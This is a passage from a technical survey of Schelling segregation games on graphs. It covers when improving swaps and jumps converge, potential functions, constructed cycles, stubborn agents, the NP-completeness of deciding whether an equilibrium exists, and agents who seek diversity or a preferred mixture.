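Again only one swap is possible at each stage. The proof for two types fails because the neighbours who outnumber a discontent agent are now mainly Cs, who take no part in the swap. In the first swap, A2 moves from a position where three of its eight neighbours are its own type to one where its only neighbour is, and B1 gains only one own-type neighbour, so the number of mixed pairs rises. Adding more Cs lowers the own-type shares further, so the same cycle works for any lower threshold.

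Echzell and colleagues also consider agents who compare their own type only with the largest other group nearby. For these agents, a regular graph no longer guarantees convergence. If τ is at most 1/k, a single own-type neighbour makes an agent content. Each agent then swaps at most once, because after the swap it has such a neighbour and neither of the two will leave. But at high thresholds the swaps can cycle. The example pads the graph with agents who are each the only member of their type, which gives every location the same number of neighbours without changing the size of the largest group. Molitor starts the range where cycles exist at 5/(k − 1) and leaves the thresholds between 1/k and that value open. On arbitrary graphs, the swaps can cycle at every τ.

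### Favourite locations on a regular graph

Agents may also have favourite locations, which they rank below being content, as in Chauhan and colleagues' model. On a regular graph with two types, if all agents have the same favourite, swaps always end at any threshold. Two agents of the same type still never swap, because they would only exchange their shares and distances. In a swap between different types, at least one agent gets no nearer to the common favourite. That agent must gain in share, so by the equal-gains identity its partner does too, and the number of mixed pairs falls.

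With individual favourites, two agents of the same type may both get nearer to where they want to be, which leaves the number of mixed pairs unchanged. Chauhan and colleagues therefore use a potential with two parts, the number of mixed pairs and the sum of all agents' distances to their favourites. They compare two placements by mixed pairs and turn to distances only in a tie. Their function falls with improving swaps. The same ranking as a single rising number is

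P = −M × (mixed pairs) − (sum of distances),

with M greater than the greatest distance D, as before. A swap that lowers mixed pairs lowers them by at least two, and it adds at most 2D to the distances, so P rises. Apart from a constant, this is the exact potential of agents who count own-type neighbours and use distance to break ties.

Chauhan and colleagues proved that every improving swap raises this potential if τ is at least 1/2. If either partner gains in capped share, the number of mixed pairs falls. Otherwise both partners swap only to get nearer to their favourite locations, and the potential rises as long as the number of mixed pairs does not increase. That number stays the same if the partners are of the same type. It also stays the same if a discontent partner keeps its share, because the identity then gives both partners a gain of zero. The remaining case is two content agents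 of different types.

Suppose two agents of different types are not neighbours and have own-type shares s and t. After they swap, their shares are 1 − t and 1 − s. Both are content before and after only if s and t lie between the threshold τ and 1 − τ. If τ is above 1/2, no such shares exist. If τ is exactly 1/2, both shares must be 1/2 and the swap changes neither. If τ is below 1/2, a range of shares qualifies, and both agents can end up with fewer own-type neighbours in order to live nearer their favourite locations. For example, on a board with eight neighbours per cell and joined edges, two agents with a threshold of 1/3 may each have five own-type neighbours. After swapping, each has three, which still meets the threshold, and the number of neighbouring pairs of different types has risen by four.

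The proof for 1/2 also covers some lower thresholds, because a threshold matters only through the number of own-type neighbours it requires. With eight neighbours, all thresholds above 3/8 and up to 1/2 require four, so they produce the same game. With four neighbours the proof covers every threshold above 1/4, and with three neighbours every threshold above 1/3. On a ring, any positive threshold up to 1/2 requires one neighbour out of two, so the proof also implies that swaps always end for τ below 1/2, which Chauhan and colleagues proved separately.

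The open cases are those in which an agent needs fewer than half of its neighbours to be of its own type. Chauhan and colleagues called convergence below 1/2, together with the convergence of jumps, the most intriguing open problem, and conjectured that a potential exists. Molitor's later treatment of favourite locations has the same three results, and the ring is the only regular graph it settles below 1/2. The potential function for full, separate blocks settles one further class. If agents measure distances between the blocks by something other than edges, such as by road, swaps end at every threshold.

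On connected k-regular graphs, any cycle of swaps must include agents who change partners, because a pair that only trades the same two locations back and forth lowers the number of mixed pairs overall. Let r be the number of own-type neighbours an agent requires, and suppose an A and a B swap towards their favourite locations while both are content. Each gives up at most k − 2r own-type neighbours. They swap back only if both are discontent, and each then gains at least k − 2r + 2, which is more than it gave up. If instead both prefer the same one of the two locations, whoever leaves it must gain a larger share of own-type neighbours, so every swap lowers the number of mixed pairs.

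### Favourite locations on other graphs

On graphs that are not regular, the guarantee for low thresholds can fail when agents have favourite locations. Chauhan and colleagues show that a swap can then increase the number of mixed pairs at τ = 0.3, even if all agents have the same favourite. For example, suppose an agent has six own-type neighbours out of eight, and its favourite location is occupied by an agent of the other type whose two neighbours are both of the first agent's type. Swapping takes the first agent to its favourite and raises the second agent's share of own-type neighbours from 0 to 1/4, but it increases the number of mixed pairs around them from four to six.

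This rules out one potential but does not produce a cycle. A cycle does occur on a map with eight locations. Three of them, u1, u2 and u3, each border the same two residents, one A and one B. Each of v1, v2 and v3 has a single neighbour, which is u3 for v1, u1 for v2 and u2 for v3. An A and a B occupy u1 and v1, and v1 is the favourite location of both. A second pair occupies u2 and v2 and prefers v2, and a third pair occupies u3 and v3 and prefers v3.

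| | u1 | u2 | u3 | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| First pair swaps | B | B | A | A | A | B |
| Second pair swaps | B | A | A | A | B | B |
| Third pair swaps | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| First pair swaps | A | A | B | B | B | A |
| Second pair swaps | A | B | B | B | A | A |
| Third pair swaps | A | B | A | B | A | B |

In every swap, the agent at the dead end has one neighbour, which is of the other type. It moves to a location with three neighbours, one of its own type, so its share rises from 0 to 1/3. Its partner's share rises from 2/3 to 1. If τ is at most 2/3, the partner was already content and gains by reaching its favourite location. If τ is above 2/3, the partner also gains from the higher share, so the cycle exists even without favourite locations.

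After six swaps every agent is back at its starting location. These swaps are improving at every positive threshold, including those below 1/2, where sequences of improving swaps always end when agents have no favourite locations. The conjectured potential therefore does not exist for graphs in general, and the question remains open only for graphs more regular than this one. This cycle cannot occur on a regular graph, because one partner's share increases in every swap, and on a regular graph each such swap lowers the number of mixed pairs.

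### Swaps between neighbours

*Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* also studies agents who can swap only with their neighbours, following Schelling's suggestion that people may be limited in how far they can move. Every swap equilibrium is also an equilibrium under this restriction, but the reverse is not always true. Wherever unrestricted swapping is guaranteed to end, swapping between neighbours is too. For agents with no threshold and no location preferences, the restriction helps on two kinds of map where unrestricted swapping can fail to end.

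On a tree, an equilibrium always exists when only neighbours can swap. One can be constructed by taking any location as the root and filling the tree from the leaves towards it, placing all agents of one type before starting on the next, and filling a location only once everything below it is full. If two neighbours are of different types, the agent nearer the root was placed later, so no agent of its type lives below the other. The agent nearer the root would therefore have no neighbour of its own type after a swap, so it refuses.

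On the grid with eight neighbours and two types, every sequence of swaps between neighbours ends. Such a swap can raise the number of mixed pairs by at most one, and only when a corner agent with no own-type neighbours swaps with an interior agent who has five out of eight, or when an edge agent with none swaps with an interior agent who has six. Before another such swap can happen at the same location, the location's other neighbours must change type, and the paper shows that this takes enough swaps that lower the number of mixed pairs to offset the rise.

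Molitor's dissertation still leaves open, for trees and for graphs in general, the paper's question of whether swaps between neighbours always end. An extension of the eight-location map proves that they do not always end on graphs in general. The extension replaces each of the three pairs with a group of two pairs, giving six locations of type u and six of type v. The u and v in each pair are neighbours, and each v is also connected to both u locations of the preceding group, where the third group precedes the first. The two residents remain and border every u. The map has 14 locations, and the agents have no favourites and no threshold.

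The groups now go through the same six stages as the pairs in the table, and the two pairs in a group swap one after the other. Before each swap, the agent at v has three neighbours, all of the other type, and its partner at u has five neighbours, three of its own type.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who moves from v to u | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Agent who moves from u to v | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

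Both agents gain from every swap, and after twelve swaps everyone is back at the start. The cycle works for any threshold above 3/5, because the agent at u has a share of 3/5 and must be discontent to move. With m residents of each type instead of one, that agent's share is (m + 2)/(2m + 3), which approaches 1/2 as m grows. Swaps between neighbours can therefore cycle for every τ above 1/2, which for two types on arbitrary graphs is the same limit as for unrestricted swaps. The map isn't a tree, because it contains closed loops, and whether swaps between neighbours always end on trees remains open.

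## Jumping to empty places when the share of one's own type matters

Vacancies make potentials harder to find, because every jump changes how many neighbours other agents have. In a full city, a swap doesn't change the number of neighbours at any location, so more neighbours of one type mean fewer of the other. With vacancies, an agent can raise its own-type share either by gaining neighbours of its own type or by getting away from the others, and no simple count of pairs captures both. If an agent whose only neighbour is of the other type jumps to a location with one own-type neighbour and three of the other type, its share rises from 0 to 1/4, but the number of mixed pairs rises by two. If an agent with two own-type neighbours out of eight jumps to a location where its only neighbour is of its own type, its share rises from 1/4 to 1, but the number of same-type pairs falls by one.

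### Rings and low thresholds

Chauhan and colleagues found a potential for the game on a ring that works for every threshold, as long as agents have no favourite locations. They give an edge weight 1 if it joins agents of different types, 1/3 if exactly one of its ends is vacant, and 0 otherwise. They show case by case that every improving jump lowers the sum of the weights.

The sum is easier to understand without the vacancies. Every agent on a ring has two edges, so the number of half-vacant edges is twice the number of agents, minus two for each pair of neighbouring agents. Substituting this into the sum leaves a constant minus one third of

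P = 2 × (same-type pairs) − (mixed pairs).

P is the exact potential of agents who value each own-type neighbour at 2 and each other neighbour at −1. On a ring there are only six possible neighbourhoods:

| Neighbours | Own-type share | Value to such an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two own | 1 | 4 |
| One own, one vacant | 1 | 2 |
| One own, one other | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two vacant | 0 | 0 |
| One other, one vacant | 0 | −1 |
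| Two other | 0 | −2 |

A neighbourhood with a higher share always has a higher value, so every jump that raises the share also raises P. For any map on which no location has more than two neighbours, Elkind and colleagues use the same weights, arranged so that the sum rises. Their proof also covers swaps, and agents who have individual friends instead of types.

For maps on which every location has Δ neighbours, Echzell and colleagues replace the weight 1/3 by a number c that lies between 1/2 − 1/(2Δ) and 1/2. They prove that the sum falls with every improving jump if τ is at most 2/Δ, for any number of types. The vacancies drop out again, and if c is Δ/(2Δ + 2), what remains is

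P = Δ × (same-type pairs) − (mixed pairs).

With this form, the proof has two cases. An agent with at least two own-type neighbours is content, because its share is at least 2/Δ. An agent who moves to raise its share therefore starts with one own-type neighbour or none. Either way, it has at least one after the move, since its share would otherwise be 0.

- The mover gains own-type neighbours. This adds at least Δ to P. The new location has at most Δ − 1 neighbours of other types, so the mixed pairs take away at most Δ − 1.
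- The mover has one own-type neighbour before and after. Its share can then rise only if it has fewer neighbours of other types, so the number of mixed pairs falls.

P rises by at least 1 in both cases. The argument uses Δ only as an upper limit, so it also works on maps where locations have different numbers of neighbours, as long as none has more than Δ. Jumping therefore always stops if τ is at most 1/2 on a grid with four neighbours per location, or at most 1/4 on Schelling's board, which has eight. This holds whether the edges of the board are open or joined.

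### Cycles above the limit

Echzell and colleagues also show that 2/Δ cannot be raised in general. For every higher threshold, they construct a map where each location has Δ neighbours and jumps can cycle. Three As, a, b and c, move between four locations. Locations 1 and 2 are neighbours, and so are 3 and 4. Location 1 also borders Δ − 2 Bs and one resident A, and location 3 borders another such group. The remaining neighbours of 2 and 4 are vacant.

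| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c | – | |
| a jumps to 4 | – | b | c | a | 2/Δ to 1 |
| b jumps to 1 | b | – | c | a | 0 to 1/(Δ − 1) |
| c jumps to 2 | b | c | – | a | 2/Δ to 1 |
| a jumps to 3 | b | c | a | – | 0 to 1/(Δ − 1) |

The occupied locations are now the same as at the start, but the three agents are in different places, and after 12 jumps everyone is back where they began. Agent a gives up one of its two own-type neighbours to get away from the Bs. This leaves b with no neighbours, so b jumps to a's old location, accepting the same Bs as neighbours in order to be next to one resident A. The first jump removes one same-type pair and Δ − 2 mixed pairs, and the second restores them. Whatever fixed values same-type and mixed pairs have, the two jumps change their total by opposite amounts, so the total cannot rise both times.

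Echzell and colleagues built their map for the purpose, but the cycle also occurs on ordinary grids. On a grid with four neighbours, adjacent squares have no neighbour in common, so the arrangement above fits directly and produces a cycle for every τ above 1/2. On a grid with eight neighbours it needs a small change, because some squares border both 1 and 2:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – |
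| B | B | 2 | – |
| B | 1 | B | – |
| A | B | B | – |

Location 1 borders six Bs, one resident A and location 2. Location 2 borders location 1, two of the same Bs and five vacant squares. Locations 3 and 4 come from a second copy of this arrangement elsewhere on the board. The first and third jumps now raise the mover's share from 1/4 to 1/3, and the second and fourth raise it from 0 to 1/7. All four jumps are improving for every τ above 1/4, so 1/4 is the exact limit on Schelling's board. Schelling tried thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2, which are above this limit, though his agents followed a different rule.

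These jumps are not best responses, because each mover could have had a share of 1 on a vacant square where the only adjacent agent was of its own type. The cycle shows that agents who accept any improvement may keep jumping forever, but it leaves open whether agents who always choose the best location could do so on the same board.

The results are similar for agents who compare their own type only with the largest other group nearby. Echzell and colleagues prove, by the same argument as for swaps, that these agents' jumps end if τ is at most 1/Δ. The cycle above also exists for these agents when τ exceeds 2/Δ. Whether their jumps always end for thresholds in between is an open question.

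### A cycle with no way out

If locations can have any number of neighbours, jumps can cycle at every threshold τ strictly between 0 and 1, even when only one improving jump is available at a time. In the example by Echzell and colleagues, six locations form a ring in the order 1, 2, d, 3, 4, f. An A lives at d and a B lives at f, and neither ever has a reason to leave. Another 2m Bs live outside the ring, m of them next to location 2 and m next to location 3. All the Bs, including the one at f, are neighbours of one another. The example requires m to be greater than both 2/τ and 1/(1 − τ). For τ = 1/2, m = 5 is enough, which gives a map of 16 locations and the following shares.

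| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | – | b | c | |
| a jumps to 2 | – | a | b | c | 0 to 1/6 |
| b jumps to 1 | b | a | – | c | 2/7 to 1/2 |
| c jumps to 3 | b | a | c | – | 0 to 1/6 |
| a jumps to 4 | b | – | c | a | 2/7 to 1/2 |

At the start, a's only neighbour is f, so a moves to location 2, where it has d as an own-type neighbour alongside the five Bs. This makes location 1, between a and f, attractive to b. When b leaves, c has no own-type neighbour and moves next to d, which makes location 4 attractive to a. No other agent can gain at any stage. For example, c has a share of 1/2 at the start and would get only 2/7 at location 2.

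The game is therefore not weakly acyclic. This happens even with only two types, whereas swaps between two types on a full map always end when τ is at most 1/2.

### When everyone has the same favourite location

Location preferences can prevent convergence even in games that have a potential function without them. Chauhan and colleagues found two cycles of six jumps each on a grid where each cell has eight neighbours. In both cycles, all agents have the same favourite location but care more about being content. One cycle works for thresholds above 1/3 and up to 1/2, the other for thresholds above 1/2 and up to 2/3.

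1. A blue agent two steps from the favourite location is discontent, with a share of 1/3 in the first cycle and 1/2 in the second. It moves to a location three steps away, where it is content.
2. A content green agent moves closer to the favourite location.
3. Another content green agent moves closer too, and one of the two now occupies the favourite location itself.
4. The blue agent returns to its old location, where it is now content, and is one step closer again.
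5. Its return makes one of the green agents discontent, and that agent goes back to its old location, two steps from the favourite.
6. The green agent on the favourite location now has no own-type neighbour, and goes back to its old location one step away.

The blue agent first moves farther from the favourite location to become content. The green agents can stay content with a lower share, so they give up some of it to move closer. The blue agent then jumps again without losing anything, but this makes the green agents' new locations worse. Echzell and colleagues point out that this cycle depends on the favourite location, whereas their own cycles don't need one.

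A shared favourite can cause a cycle even on a ring, where jumps otherwise end for every threshold. One example is a ring of nine locations, with three Bs side by side and As on five of the other six locations. These six are numbered 1 to 6 in order, so that 1 and 6 each border a B. Everyone's favourite is the location of the middle B, which is two steps from 1 and 6, three from 2 and 5, and four from 3 and 4. The threshold τ is at most 1/2, so one own-type neighbour is always enough.

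| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mover's share | Mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | r | s | t | u | v | | |
| u jumps to 1 | u | r | s | t | – | v | 1 to 1/2 | 3 to 2 |
| v jumps to 5 | u | r | s | t | v | – | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| r jumps to 6 | u | – | s | t | v | r | 1 to 1/2 | 3 to 2 |
| u jumps to 2 | – | u | s | t | v | r | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |

After three such rounds all agents are back at their starting locations. Only one location is vacant at any time, so each of these jumps is the mover's best response. The agents could also settle if s moved to location 1 at the start. Everyone would then be content, and the vacancy at location 3 would be further from the favourite than any occupied location except location 4, which is equally far.

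The potential P for the ring fails at the first jump. Agent u moves from a place with two neighbours of its own type to a place with one neighbour of its own type and one of type B. This lowers P by 3, but u still jumps because it remains content and gets closer to its favourite place.

A variant of this cycle works at every positive threshold. In it, the three locations around the favourite are vacant, and the Bs live between 3 and 4 on a longer ring. Every share in the cycle is then 0 or 1, and all four jumps are still improving, though not always the best available. The jumps are improving even for agents who have no threshold and use distance only to choose between equal shares. Such agents always settle on separate blocks, because two locations with equal shares count equally in the potential. On a ring they may count differently, since a share of 1 can come from one own-type neighbour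 or two.

### Stubborn agents and a chase between three locations

Stubborn agents never move, but they can keep other agents moving. Elkind and colleagues describe two red agents who are free to move between three locations, x, y and z, while all other agents are stubborn. Locations x and y are neighbours, and z borders neither.

| Location | Stubborn neighbours | Share if the other mover is not next door | Share if it is |
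|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 red, 2 blue | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| y | 41 red, 80 blue | 41/121 ≈ 0.339 | 42/122 ≈ 0.344 |
| z | 5 red, 7 blue | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 | – |

The two movers can occupy x and y, x and z, or y and z. In each case exactly one of them can gain.

| Occupied | Improving jump | Mover's share |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | from y to z | 42/122 to 5/12 |
| x and z | from x to y | 1/3 to 41/121 |
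| y and z | from z to x | 5/12 to 1/2 |

The third jump leads back to the first row with the two agents swapped, and three more jumps return both to where they started. No placement is an equilibrium, so the game has no potential of any kind. The game also has the same structure as the one with two agents and a single vacancy, where all possible jumps form one loop of six. The gains around this loop sum to about 0.32 instead of zero.

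The sum is positive because a second red agent on the edge between x and y raises the share more at x than at y. The increase is 1/6 at x, which has only three stubborn neighbours, but only about 0.005 at y, which has 121. The movers always join each other by jumping to x, where the gain from being together is larger, and separate by leaving y, where the loss is very small.

Far fewer stubborn agents are enough if τ is above 1/2. Let x have no stubborn neighbours, y have one red and three blue, and z have one red and one blue. The three jumps then raise the mover's share from 2/5 to 1/2, from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/2 to 1. The same design works at any positive threshold. The stubborn neighbours of y must include one red agent and enough blue agents to keep the share at y below τ even when a red agent is at x. The share at z must lie between that share and τ.

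Stubborn agents do not prevent convergence when the threshold τ is at most 2/Δ, where Δ is the maximum number of neighbours of any location. Keeping some agents in place only removes jumps, so the potential function for these thresholds still rises with every jump that remains.

### A tree without an equilibrium

Chauhan and colleagues had stated that an equilibrium always exists for both jumps and swaps when agents have no location preferences. Elkind and colleagues corrected this with counterexamples that contain no stubborn agents. Their example for jumps with two types is a tree with 11 locations and five agents of each type, leaving one location vacant. The root is connected to a hub, the hub to three branch locations, and each branch location to two leaves. The agents have no threshold. However they are placed, at least one can gain by jumping to the vacant location, so no equilibrium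 exists.

- If the root is vacant, let T be the type of the agent on the hub. The other four Ts live on the three branches, which have three locations each, so at least one branch contains both types. A T on that branch has a neighbour of the other type, and would get a share of 1 at the root.
- If the hub is vacant, the agent at the root, of type T, has no neighbours. If there is a T on any branch location, the root agent gains by moving to the hub. If not, the other four Ts are all on leaves below agents of the other type, with a share of 0, and would get 1/4 on the hub.
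- If a branch location is vacant, the agents on its two leaves have no neighbours. If they are of the same type, either of them gains by moving up. If they differ, the one of the same type as the hub agent gains.
- If a leaf is vacant, let T be the type of the agent on the branch location above it. Any other T with a neighbour of the other type would get a share of 1 on the leaf. There is always such an agent. Otherwise the hub, the root and the other two branches, eight locations in all, would hold agents of a single type, and each type has only five.

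Elkind and colleagues note that the example also works for thresholds between 3/4 and 1. No location on this tree has more than four neighbours, so for thresholds up to 1/2 every sequence of improving jumps on it ends in an equilibrium.

An equilibrium always exists on some simple maps. For maps with at most two neighbours per location, this follows from the potential. On a star, a centre with any number of leaves, any placement with a strategic agent at the centre is an equilibrium. Each agent on a leaf has only the centre as a neighbour, so another leaf would be no better. The agent at the centre would gain nothing by jumping to a leaf, because it would then have no neighbours. If a stubborn agent is at the centre, the strategic agents are indifferent between all the leaves.

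Elkind and colleagues also consider agents who count themselves in the share, so that an agent with f own-type neighbours and e others has utility (f + 1)/(f + e + 1). Such an agent would rather live alone than among agents of other types. Stubborn agents can again prevent an equilibrium, and the paper leaves open whether one always exists without them.

### How hard it is to tell

A map with a potential function always has an equilibrium. Other maps may not, and Elkind and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Checking whether a given placement is an equilibrium is easy, since one only has to try every jump. But no efficient method can decide for every map whether an equilibrium exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved efficiently.

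The proof turns Clique, a known hard problem, into a question about agents. Clique asks whether a given graph H contains q nodes that are all neighbours of one another. For q of at least 5, Elkind and colleagues build a three-part map with q red agents who can move, while all other agents are stubborn.

| Part | Locations open to the movers | Share there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy of H, with q − 2 stubborn blues next to every location | (q − 1)/(2q − 3) for each mover if the movers fill a clique of size q |
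| 2 | q − 2 locations, each next to 2q + 1 stubborn reds and 2q − 1 stubborn blues | (2q + 1)/(4q) |
| 3 | The locations x, y and z from the chase above | At most 1/2 |

If H contains a clique of size q, the movers can occupy it. For q = 5, each of them then has a share of 4/7, about 0.571, while part 2 offers 11/20, or 0.55, so none of them leaves. If there is no such clique, any group of movers in part 1 includes one with q − 2 blue neighbours and at most q − 2 red ones. Its share is at most 1/2, so it prefers part 2. Part 2 has room for only q − 2 agents. The last two would have a share of at most 1/(q − 1) in part 1, which is lower than anything in part 3, so they end up in part 3 and keep moving in response to each other forever. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when H has the clique.

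The same question is NP-complete for swaps. The proof also reduces from Clique, but it replaces x, y and z with a tree on which ten agents have no swap equilibrium, and it attaches stubborn agents to every location.

Both proofs rely on stubborn agents. Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues showed in *Equilibria in Schelling Games* (2022) that the two problems remain NP-complete when every agent is free to move. They replace each stubborn agent with an ordinary one of the same type, attach many dead-end locations to its home, and fill them with agents of that type. Let D be the largest number of neighbours any location has on the original map. More than D/(D + 1) of the replacement's neighbours are of its own type. The original map is arranged so that every location open to the movers borders stubborn agents of both types. Each of these locations therefore offers a share of at most (D − 1)/D, so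 the replacement never wants to leave.

It is harder to ensure that the right type occupies these homes in every equilibrium. Kreisel and colleagues do this by making the structure for one type much larger than the one for the other. If agents of the smaller type settle in the larger structure, some agent can always gain by moving. For jumps, the proof must also show that no location in the larger structure stays vacant.

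An equilibrium is easier to find on trees, for which Elkind and colleagues give an algorithm that works from the leaves to the root. For each location, it records which combinations of properties are possible below it, such as the number of agents of each type and the lowest share that any of them has. For a fixed number of types, the running time is polynomial in the number of agents. The degree of the polynomial rises with the number of types, and Elkind and colleagues leave open whether this can be avoided. The algorithm can find an equilibrium if the tree has one, but this does not settle whether agents who move one at a time would ever reach it.

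## Agents who want difference, variety or balance

When agents want neighbours of other types, or a balanced mixture, the game has a potential on some maps and best-response moves can cycle on others, as when agents prefer their own type. When agents move by jumping to vacant locations, convergence depends largely on how many there are.

### Neighbours of other types

*Diversity-seeking jump games in networks* (Narayanan, Sabbagh and Voudouris, 2025) studies agents who want a high share of neighbours of other types. An agent with f neighbours of its own type and e of other types has utility e/(f + e). An agent without neighbours gets 0 both in this game and in the game where agents want neighbours of their own type, so one game is not simply the reverse of the other.

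On a regular map with one vacancy, the number of mixed pairs is a potential for agents who want neighbours of other types. If each location has k neighbours, a mover has k neighbours before and after its jump, or k − 1 both times if the vacancy was next door. A jump that raises the share of other types around the mover therefore also raises their number, and each one adds a mixed pair. Under the same conditions, the argument also works for agents who want their own type. Their jumps raise the number of same-type pairs, so the jumps eventually end, whatever the threshold.

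If no location has more than two neighbours, the jumps end with any number of vacancies. The potential that Elkind and colleagues found for such maps covers any mutual friendships, and here an agent's friends are the agents of other types. This gives

P = 2 × (mixed pairs) − (same-type pairs),

the ring potential for own-type seekers with the two kinds of pair exchanged. Narayanan and colleagues use a falling sum in which a same-type pair counts 1, an edge with a vacant end counts m and a mixed pair counts 0. They allow any m between 0 and 1, but m has to be above 1/2. Otherwise the sum doesn't fall when an agent without neighbours moves in between one agent of its own type and one of another.

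The jumps also come to an end when the graph is a spider (a tree in which only one location has more than two neighbours) with one vacancy. A single jump can raise the weighted sum for any m, but every long enough sequence of jumps lowers it. By contrast, when agents want neighbours of their own type, their jumps can cycle on a spider.

On other trees, moves can cycle with only one vacancy. In the cycle, two red agents move between locations x, y and z, of which only x and y are neighbours.

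| Location | Other neighbours | Share of other types if the second mover is not next door | Share if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 blue | 1 | 1/2 |
| y | 1 red, 5 blue | 5/6 | 5/7 |
| z | 3 red, 4 blue | 4/7 | – |

When the movers are at x and y, the one at x moves to z, raising its share from 1/2 to 4/7. The one at y then moves to x, raising its share from 5/6 to 1, and the one at z moves to y, raising its share from 4/7 to 5/7. The movers again occupy x and y, so the cycle can repeat. The two red agents in Elkind and colleagues' example also cycle through three locations, although they want to be neighbours and these movers want to be apart.

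Every tree nevertheless has an equilibrium if all agents are free to move. With one vacancy, Narayanan and colleagues leave a leaf vacant, call it the root, and sort the agents by type. They fill the levels at an odd distance from the root, starting with the deepest, and then the even levels from the top down. If the agent next to the root is red, agents of all other types have no neighbour of their own type, and a red agent would gain nothing by moving to the vacancy. For trees with more vacancies, they move some red agents to locations next to agents of other types.

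With more vacancies, jumps on regular maps can cycle. For every k of at least 4, this happens on some map with k neighbours per location and k vacancies. For k = 4, a red agent first raises its share from 0 to 1/2, then a blue agent raises its share from 3/4 to 1, and then the same red agent raises its share from 2/3 to 3/4. The two agents then exchange roles. It is not known whether cycles exist for k = 3, or for k = 4 with two or three vacancies. On separate blocks, agents who count themselves in the share always settle, as the bakers and millers do.

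### Counting types

Even if all of an agent's neighbours differ from it in type, they may all be of the same type. In *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs*, an agent's utility is the number of types other than its own among its neighbours. A red agent has a utility of 1 with five green neighbours and 2 with one green and one blue neighbour.

These agents' moves can cycle on a small map with two rows of six locations. Each row forms a ring, and every location also borders the one directly above or below it, so it has three neighbours. The agents in the bottom row are B, G, R, B, G and R. The table shows the top row.

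| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | B | G | – | – | – |
| R jumps to 4 | – | B | G | R | – | – |
| B jumps to 5 | – | – | G | R | B | – |
| G jumps to 6 | – | – | – | R | B | G |
| R jumps to 1 | R | – | – | – | B | G |
| B jumps to 2 | R | B | – | – | – | G |
| G jumps to 3 | R | B | G | – | – | – |

At the start, the R at 1 has a B beside it and a B below it, so its utility is 1. It jumps to 4, where it has a G beside it and a B below it, so its utility is 2. The B at 2 now has two Gs for neighbours, so it jumps in front of the R. Each jump raises the mover's utility from 1 to 2.

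All the other agents have a utility of 2 throughout, the highest possible with three types. The jump in the table is therefore the only improving one at every stage, so the game is not weakly acyclic. It does have an equilibrium, because if the B and the G in the top row swapped places at the start, all nine agents would have a utility of 2. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* constructs an equilibrium for every map of this shape, and for all trees and all grids with joined edges.

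The cycle needs three vacancies. With one vacancy, the jumps end on every map. Suppose a red agent leaves location s, where it has x other types around it, for the vacancy d. Location d must border at least x + 1 types other than red. Once the agent has left, s is the vacancy, and it borders at most x + 1 types, namely the x others and perhaps red. The number of types around the vacancy therefore never rises. If it stays the same, s borders a red agent and d did not, so the mover has left own-type neighbours and gained none, and the number of same-type pairs falls. The paper argues from there by induction, but the two facts also combine into one potential,

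P = −M × (types around the vacancy) − (same-type pairs),

with M greater than the number of edges.

The jumps also end in three other cases.

- There are only two types. An agent then moves only to raise its utility from 0 to 1. The neighbours it leaves are all of its own type and lose nothing, and its new neighbours can only gain, so total utility is a potential.
- No location has more than two neighbours. Twice the number of mixed pairs, plus the number of vacancies that border at most one type, is a potential.
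- Every location has three neighbours and two are vacant. For each vacancy, count the types around it. Add the two counts to the number of same-type pairs, double the sum, and add 1 if the vacancies are neighbours. The result falls with every improving jump.

Convergence is easier to prove for swaps. *Diversity-seeking swap games in networks* (Li, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) proves that sequences of improving swaps end on every map under three utilities: the number of other types among an agent's neighbours, the number of neighbours of other types, and a utility of 1 for having any such neighbour and 0 for having none. The number of neighbouring pairs of different types is a potential for all three, and an exact one for the second. Under the third, each swap takes both partners from having only neighbours of their own type to having none of their own type.

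Suppose agents want as many types as possible among their neighbours, and an A at u swaps with a B at v that is not its neighbour. Types other than A and B cancel in the sum of the two gains. The sum is 1 if u borders another A, plus 1 if v borders another B, minus 1 if v borders an A, minus 1 if u borders a B. If both agents gain, each gains at least 1, so the sum must be 2, its maximum. Each agent therefore had neighbours of its own type before the swap and has none after it, so the number of mixed pairs rises. Neighbours never both gain from a swap, because each would get the number of types that the other had.

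### A preferred mixture

Some agents may want neither similarity nor difference but a particular mixture. In the General Social Survey of 1982, 54% of black respondents in the United States chose a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, and 14% chose one that was all black. Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, in *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability*, model such tastes for swaps between two types, and Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games*, do so for jumps. Agents count themselves, so the own-type share is s = (f + 1)/(f + e + 1). Utility p(s) rises from 0 at s = 0 to its maximum at a peak Λ and falls back to 0 at s = 1. The two sides have the same shape after stretching, so that for s above Λ

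p(s) = p(Λ(1 − s)/(1 − Λ)).

With the peak at 1/2, a share of 2/3 is worth as much as 1/3.

If the peak Λ is at most 1/2 and the numbers of neighbours at any two locations differ by at most one, every sequence of improving swaps ends. A red agent with too few red neighbours lives mostly among greens, so a green agent in its place would have too many of its own type. Two agents therefore both gain from a swap only if each has more of its own type around it than it wants. The swap lowers both agents' shares of their own type, and the number of neighbouring same-type pairs falls. For example, let Λ be 1/2 on a board with eight neighbours per location. A red agent with six red neighbours and a distant green agent with six green neighbours each have a share of 7/9, counting themselves. After they swap, each has two neighbours of its own type and a share of 1/3, and the number of same-type pairs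 around them falls from twelve to four.

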